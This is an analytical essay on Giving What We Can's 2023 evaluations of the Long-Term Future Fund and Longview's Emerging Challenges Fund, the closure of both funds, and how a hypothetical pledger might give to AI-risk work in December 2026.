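For its first round of evaluations, in 2023, Giving What We Can (GWWC) picked two evaluators in each of three causes. It favoured those whose advice its donors already followed, and it asked 16 other fundraising organisations which reviews would help them most. Six of them named Longview Philanthropy, which advises very wealthy donors and ran the Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2024, GWWC also considered how likely it was to reach a defensible conclusion in the time available, according to its *Our 2024 evaluations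 of evaluators*. That is sensible for a small team, but it disfavours AI risk funds, because firm conclusions about AI risk are hard to reach.

Researchers begin each evaluation by using a standard list of questions to request documents. They then pick the few questions that would decide the verdict, show them to the evaluator under review for comment, and investigate until they think they can justify a decision. In both 2023 and 2024, each evaluation took about ten days of researchers' time, including planning and correspondence.

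Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, reproduces the standard list of questions about an evaluator. The list begins with the evaluator's values, such as whose interests it counts and how much. Most of the other questions concern the quality of its work: whether it is trying to find the best use of money, how good its methods are, whether it has enough staff and expertise, and what incentives might distort its choices. One question is how often it turns down a charity after seriously investigating it.

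At first GWWC wanted evaluators that reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities according to some plausible set of values. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard. Townsend therefore explained it as a comparison, in which an evaluator passes if none of the alternatives GWWC has examined is clearly better. The difficulty of passing depends on those alternatives. A new global health fund has to match GiveWell, whereas in 2023 the two catastrophic-risk funds were compared only with each other.

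### Recommended and supported

If the verdict is favourable, GWWC lists the evaluator's fund or chosen charities as recommended, and may also give it a share of GWWC's own fund for that cause. Other programmes on the donation platform are only "supported", which is a lower standard. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says a supported programme must fit GWWC's charitable purpose, work on an important problem and appear, from public information, to take a reasonably promising approach.

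GWWC cut its list of recommendations to five charities and five funds in 2024 because it had stopped listing programmes on the recommendation of evaluators it hadn't examined or had decided not to rely on. Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund no longer qualified. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* explains that the fund would have made the old list because Longview runs it, but GWWC hadn't investigated that fund specifically.

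"Supported" therefore covers both programmes that GWWC evaluated and decided not to recommend and programmes it has never evaluated. GWWC evaluated Founders Pledge's global health fund in 2024 and decided not to recommend it, but it has never evaluated Founders Pledge's fund for catastrophic risks. Both remained on the platform under the same label. Donors have to read about each programme to find out which group it belongs to.

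### The Long-Term Future Fund

Townsend wrote GWWC's 2023 reports on both catastrophic-risk funds. According to GWWC's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. It also had room for much more funding, so an extra donation was more likely to pay for something worthwhile. GWWC knew of no clearly better option.

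GWWC's main reservation was that the fund's managers didn't document their reasons for making grants fully or well enough. Applicants also waited too long for an answer. GWWC attributed both problems to growth that the managers had struggled to keep up with.

The Long-Term Future Fund grew quickly. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, its outgoing chair reports that it received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The share of applications it accepted rose from 16% to 30%. The applicants may have improved, the fund may have had more money for each good one, or its standards may have fallen. Better records of the fund managers' reasoning would have helped GWWC tell which of these explained the rise.

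### The Emerging Challenges Fund

Townsend had more material to review at Longview. GWWC got partial access to private information on every grant the Emerging Challenges Fund had made, including nearly the full internal case for several. For the other grants, it saw what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some of the considerations. Longview also shared its reasoning on six other grants or investigations, along with its grantee questionnaires, internal grantmaking guide and an annotated list of its advisers.

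The report describes two grants in detail but gives no names. The fund itself made the first, after another funder referred the project to Longview. Longview checked references for the people involved and consulted two independent advisers, who were among the best qualified Townsend could think of. It made further funding conditional on the first year's results. Townsend looked for gaps in the reasoning and found no significant ones. But GWWC didn't know the grant's technical field, so his review could show only that the argument was logical and fairly complete. Longview and its advisers had to judge whether its premises were true.

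The second was an older Longview grant from outside the fund, to an organisation GWWC knew well. Longview had considered the case against the grant and forecast what the organisation would achieve, but had listed only good points about the people it was funding. Townsend compared the forecasts with public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected. This single case is the closest the report comes to testing Longview's judgement against results.

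Other investigations were less thorough. Longview didn't always make forecasts, and it checked them only when considering whether to renew a grant. In at least one case it had barely discussed how large the grant should be. Townsend saw only one project that Longview had investigated closely and then rejected, which is little evidence of how well it decides what to reject.

Longview also had no standard scoring system or fixed funding threshold for its grants. It ranked the available projects informally and funded the best. Longview persuaded Townsend that this was reasonable for a funder making few grants, because keeping a scoring system up to date would take time away from finding and investigating projects.

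Townsend recommended the fund because Longview's process was sound, its grants were plausibly very cost-effective, and a broad range of donors could understand what it supported. GWWC again knew of no clearly better alternative.

### An even split

GWWC gave each fund half of the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund, although they were quite different:

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
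|---|---|---|
| Share of grants related to AI | Higher | Lower |
| Typical recipients | Individuals and small, new projects | Larger organisations |
| Grants | Many and small | Few and large |
| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Room to improve its process | More | Less |
| Chance that someone else would have paid | Lower | Higher |

Townsend found no reason GWWC could defend for thinking an extra dollar would do more good in one fund than in the other. Both had shown they could give away millions of dollars a year and seemed able to give more, so GWWC's money was unlikely to leave either short of good projects. The even split therefore reflects GWWC's uncertainty about which fund is better, not a finding that they are equal. Townsend had once suspected that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants were more cost-effective, but gave up that view after studying both funds.

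The last row of the table matters to anyone donating to reduce AI risk. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical pledger, gives $8,000 to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which uses it for part of a grant to an AI policy group. If one of Longview's wealthy clients would otherwise have paid that part, the group is no better off. Ruth has in effect given the client $8,000 to spend on something else, which could be AI safety, nuclear policy or something personal.

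Longview was open about this, and Townsend didn't think it was necessarily a drawback, as long as the other funder also spends its money well. The evaluation therefore covered Longview's grants outside the fund and its coordination with other funders. Townsend saw plenty of indirect evidence of this coordination but didn't check detailed examples.

### Evaluating a fund that GWWC helped create

Giving What We Can (GWWC) had the idea for the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022 and asked Longview to choose its grants. GWWC staff wrote the launch announcement and the grant reports. GWWC gave up this role in November 2023, the month it published the evaluation, so that it could judge the fund more impartially. It made that decision partway through the evaluation, when much of the work was already done.

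Longview Philanthropy describes a larger role for GWWC, saying the fund paid for grants Longview recommended "with input from" GWWC. If that input affected which projects got money, Townsend was partly reviewing choices that colleagues had helped make.

GWWC, Longview and EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, were also legally connected at the time, as projects of Effective Ventures. GWWC separated from Effective Ventures in 2024, which removed that conflict of interest from later evaluations.

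GWWC argues that some conflicts of interest are almost unavoidable in such a small field and that it should disclose them. It also asked three outsiders to comment on a draft of the Longview report. Two of them worked for Founders Pledge, whose own catastrophic-risk fund competes for the same donors, so they had little reason to be lenient with Longview. GWWC also acknowledges its own failings in the report. Longview's internal documents nearly always considered the case against a grant, but the public reports that GWWC wrote left it out, and Townsend accepted much of the blame on GWWC's behalf.

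This candour makes favouritism less likely but doesn't rule it out. Townsend counted it in the fund's favour that its purpose closely matched that of the Risks and Resilience Fund, which GWWC was setting up. GWWC had also pushed for the creation of the fund he was evaluating, so the match is not surprising.

### Three years on the same verdicts

GWWC relied on the 2023 verdicts until the funds closed. It evaluated no catastrophic-risk funder in 2024, and in 2025 it evaluated only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's wellbeing. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists both risk funds among the next priorities for re-evaluation. Townsend had hoped to examine Founders Pledge's risk fund in 2024, but GWWC still hasn't.

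*GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (Whitfield and Hoeijmakers, 2024) argues for keeping older verdicts because the quality of a grantmaker changes more slowly than the work of a single charity. By the same reasoning, GWWC had stopped recommending The Humane League, an animal charity, in 2024 because the evidence from the year before was out of date.

The rule is a poor fit for the Long-Term Future Fund. Several permanent managers joined and left during the outgoing chair's time there, and Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, thinks its record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. If so, the quality of its grants could change as fast as its staff. GWWC has treated staff changes as a reason for doubt elsewhere. In 2024 it didn't recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund, partly because the senior researcher in charge had just left.

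### Grants without a measure of success

Founders Pledge's global health fund also failed GWWC's evaluation, because GWWC could check its calculations and found problems in them. The fund aimed for every grant to do at least ten times as much good per dollar as giving cash through GiveDirectly. In one of the three grants GWWC examined, a stray zero had turned an estimate of 12 times into 42. In another, the wrong death rate had inflated the effect by about half, and correcting it took the grant below the fund's bar. The third relied on a 35% chance that a new technology would spread widely, and GWWC thought the fund hadn't justified that figure.

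GWWC couldn't check AI grants in this way. Townsend notes that the field has no agreed measure of success and little direct feedback on what works. Experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. If a funder publishes no estimates, evaluators also have no figures to check for errors.

In the discussion under the 2024 results, the commenter huw objected that GWWC shows its risk funds alongside GiveWell's charities, which had led huw to assume that GWWC was about equally confident in both. Townsend, who had left GWWC by then, replied that it aims to help donors do the most good given their own values, and that someone who takes AI risk very seriously would probably still want to give to these funds even if their evaluations were weaker than GiveWell's. Huw thought GWWC could still signal how strong each evaluation was. Townsend saw no easy way to do this and worried that warning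 labels could make donors underrate the funds. Huw later proposed a small label next to riskier options, with a link to an explanation.

Townsend gives a good reason for recommending something to people who care about AI, but it doesn't justify presenting that recommendation in the same way as one with far stronger evidence. Another commenter, Elliot Davies, added that a funder hoping for a few big successes can still estimate how much good a success would do, how likely it is, and what the early signs would be. GWWC could ask AI funds for such estimates, even very rough ones.

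Whitfield answered that GWWC's evaluations put pressure on evaluators in every cause to improve, because one that falls behind its rivals may lose its recommendation. That pressure was weak for AI risk, since no new evaluation took place for three years.

Poor measurement also makes the chosen projects look better than they are, as a commenter called Jason illustrated in the same discussion. In Jason's example, a fund can support 16 of 100 projects, all worth almost exactly 10 units of good per dollar. If its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3, it will choose the 16 projects it overestimates most. Each will appear to be worth about 13 or more, and the average will be about 14.6.

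Karthik Tadepalli replied that this matters less when the projects differ in value. If their true values also had a standard deviation of 3, the chosen 16 would appear to be worth about 16.5 on average but actually be worth about 13.2, so half of their apparent advantage would be real. AI projects probably vary enormously in value, and so do funders' errors in judging them. A fund's managers can sincerely believe that they support excellent projects and write persuasive reasons for each while still choosing partly by luck, and GWWC can't detect this by reading those reasons.

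### Why both funds closed

The Long-Term Future Fund closed because its managers wanted to move on to other projects they thought more valuable. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, from August 2026, Parikh explains that few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but that several funders now run large programmes for the same kinds of work. Parikh also doubts that full-time grantmakers spend enough time doing research or building organisations to spot good ideas that others overlook.

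The law was another obstacle. Some of the grants that Parikh found most exciting went to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy. These grants created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds, so Parikh had begun to avoid certain grants. Pledgers who want to support unusual AI projects may have the same difficulty with any fund inside a large charity.

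The managers decided to give about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other projects concerned with the long-term future. Much of it will go through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the managers. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and funders choose which evaluators to follow. Funders who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The platform waived its fees, normally 5% in total, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader replied that the greater danger was money going to friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it, which a fee waiver does not prevent.

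The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened as the old fund's successor. Parikh wanted a different name so that donors would judge the new team on its own record.

Longview also had better uses for its time. In *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview Philanthropy explains that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that its own strength is advising major donors. The fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview's November appeal, *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). That was about 3% of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year.

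Longview now suggests that its former donors consider GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund. Longview says it hasn't evaluated that fund in depth, but mentions in the fund's favour that it has given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. GWWC had chosen the Emerging Challenges Fund after evaluating Longview. A donor who follows Longview's suggestion is therefore relying largely on GWWC's opinion of the Emerging Challenges Fund, which has closed.

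### One evaluator ready out of eight

GWWC decided that its approval of the Long-Term Future Fund didn't extend to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new full-time managers and a slightly different remit. It supports the new fund but doesn't recommend it. GWWC takes the $0.9 million the old managers handed over as a good sign, since they could have spent it themselves. The sign is modest, because they kept control of three times as much and Parikh is staying on as an adviser to the new fund.

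Giving What We Can wanted to evaluate several funders in 2026. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it approached eight, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. It aimed to have a result by December, but none had appeared as of early that month.

Even a good result would do little for AI safety, because the nuclear fund supports work such as preventing unauthorised launches and controlling escalation between nuclear powers. A donor whose main concern is that nobody can control advanced AI would be funding different work. The nuclear fund may well have room for more money, though. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes a funding round in which a nuclear consortium had over $68 million in promising proposals and awarded $5.4 million.

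If the nuclear fund passes, GWWC will probably give it part of what the Risks and Resilience Fund has received since October. GWWC doesn't expect to give it all the money from the last quarter of 2026, and will hold the rest until the wider evaluations planned for early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to have the Transformative AI Fund evaluated then, when the fund should have made enough grants to be judged. GWWC expects to return to quarterly grants from the second quarter.

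If no evaluator passes, GWWC's researchers expect to choose projects themselves after consulting experts. They have avoided doing this since 2023, and Townsend acknowledged that they lacked deep expertise in the field.

### Waiting for an evaluation or giving now

Suppose Ruth has $8,000 to give in December 2026 and wants it to reduce the risk from AI.

| What she does | How much goes to AI work | When projects get it | Whose judgement she relies on |
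|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to the Risks and Resilience Fund | Unknown; some may go to nuclear policy | Mostly after the evaluations of early 2027 | GWWC's and that of the evaluators it approves |
| Gives to the Transformative AI Fund | Almost all | As the fund approves applications | A new team's |
| Keeps the money until spring | Up to her | After she decides | Her own, with GWWC's new evaluations to help |

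Giving What We Can still considers its own fund the best public option for donors who want the latest research to guide where their money goes, especially if they are sympathetic to several views about which risks matter most. It would rather hold money for a few months than make a less informed choice. Its researchers can also read internal documents that Ruth would never see, and may find problems she would miss.

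The case for the Transformative AI Fund is mostly about timing. EA Funds expects many more donations from people who have become rich through AI, and cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of $37–100 billion a year in additional philanthropy. It argues that AI safety has too few organisations to spend such sums well. New groups need time to grow, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. The fund will typically give $10,000 to $150,000, mainly for technical safety research, AI policy and work that supports them. It will fund biosecurity or nuclear projects only where they involve AI.

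Parikh's account of the field weakens this argument somewhat, because if other funders already run large programmes for small AI safety grants, some of the new fund's projects would be funded elsewhere. EA Funds replies that many institutions don't make grants this small or answer applicants within weeks. It also warns that most of its grants will achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest, and suggests that people who don't accept this shouldn't donate.

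The new team is largely untested. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, but the fund was still hiring a second full-time grantmaker when it opened. EA Funds warned applicants to expect slower answers in the first months. The fund already has almost $1 million, so it might not spend Ruth's $8,000 much sooner than GWWC would, although EA Funds believes the fund could use several times what it has.

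The choice depends on how much a delay costs and how much an evaluation could improve her decision. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that the Transformative AI Fund does only half as much good as the best AI fund she could find, and a 70% chance that it is just as good. Giving to it now is then worth 85% of the ideal:

*0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85*

Even if GWWC's evaluations always identified the best fund, waiting for them would be worthwhile only if the delay reduced the value of her gift by less than 15%. Ten days of research can't identify the best fund every time, so the acceptable loss from waiting is smaller than 15%.

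If Ruth cares only about AI, GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund looks worse still. About 70% of its past grants may have gone to AI safety. If so, a donation to it can be worth at most 70% of the ideal to her, however good the evaluations are. For a donor who cares equally about pandemics and nuclear war, the other 30% isn't a loss, and the fund is a much better choice.

GWWC's own advice also gives Ruth a reason not to choose its default. GWWC suggests the unevaluated funds on its platform to people who want their money spent sooner or who hold a particular view of how to reduce risk, and both are true of Ruth. One of these funds, Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund, supports talks on advanced AI between American and Chinese experts, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). It would suit Ruth only if she thinks rivalry between governments is a large part of the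 danger.

She could also keep the money until spring, read GWWC's evaluations then, and still give everything to AI safety. The 10% Pledge allows this because pledgers can catch up on a missed year. She might never get round to giving the money, but paying it into a donor-advised fund would prevent that and secure her tax deduction for 2026. She may not need to wait until spring, though, because EA Funds has promised the Transformative AI Fund's first report on its grants before the end of the year.
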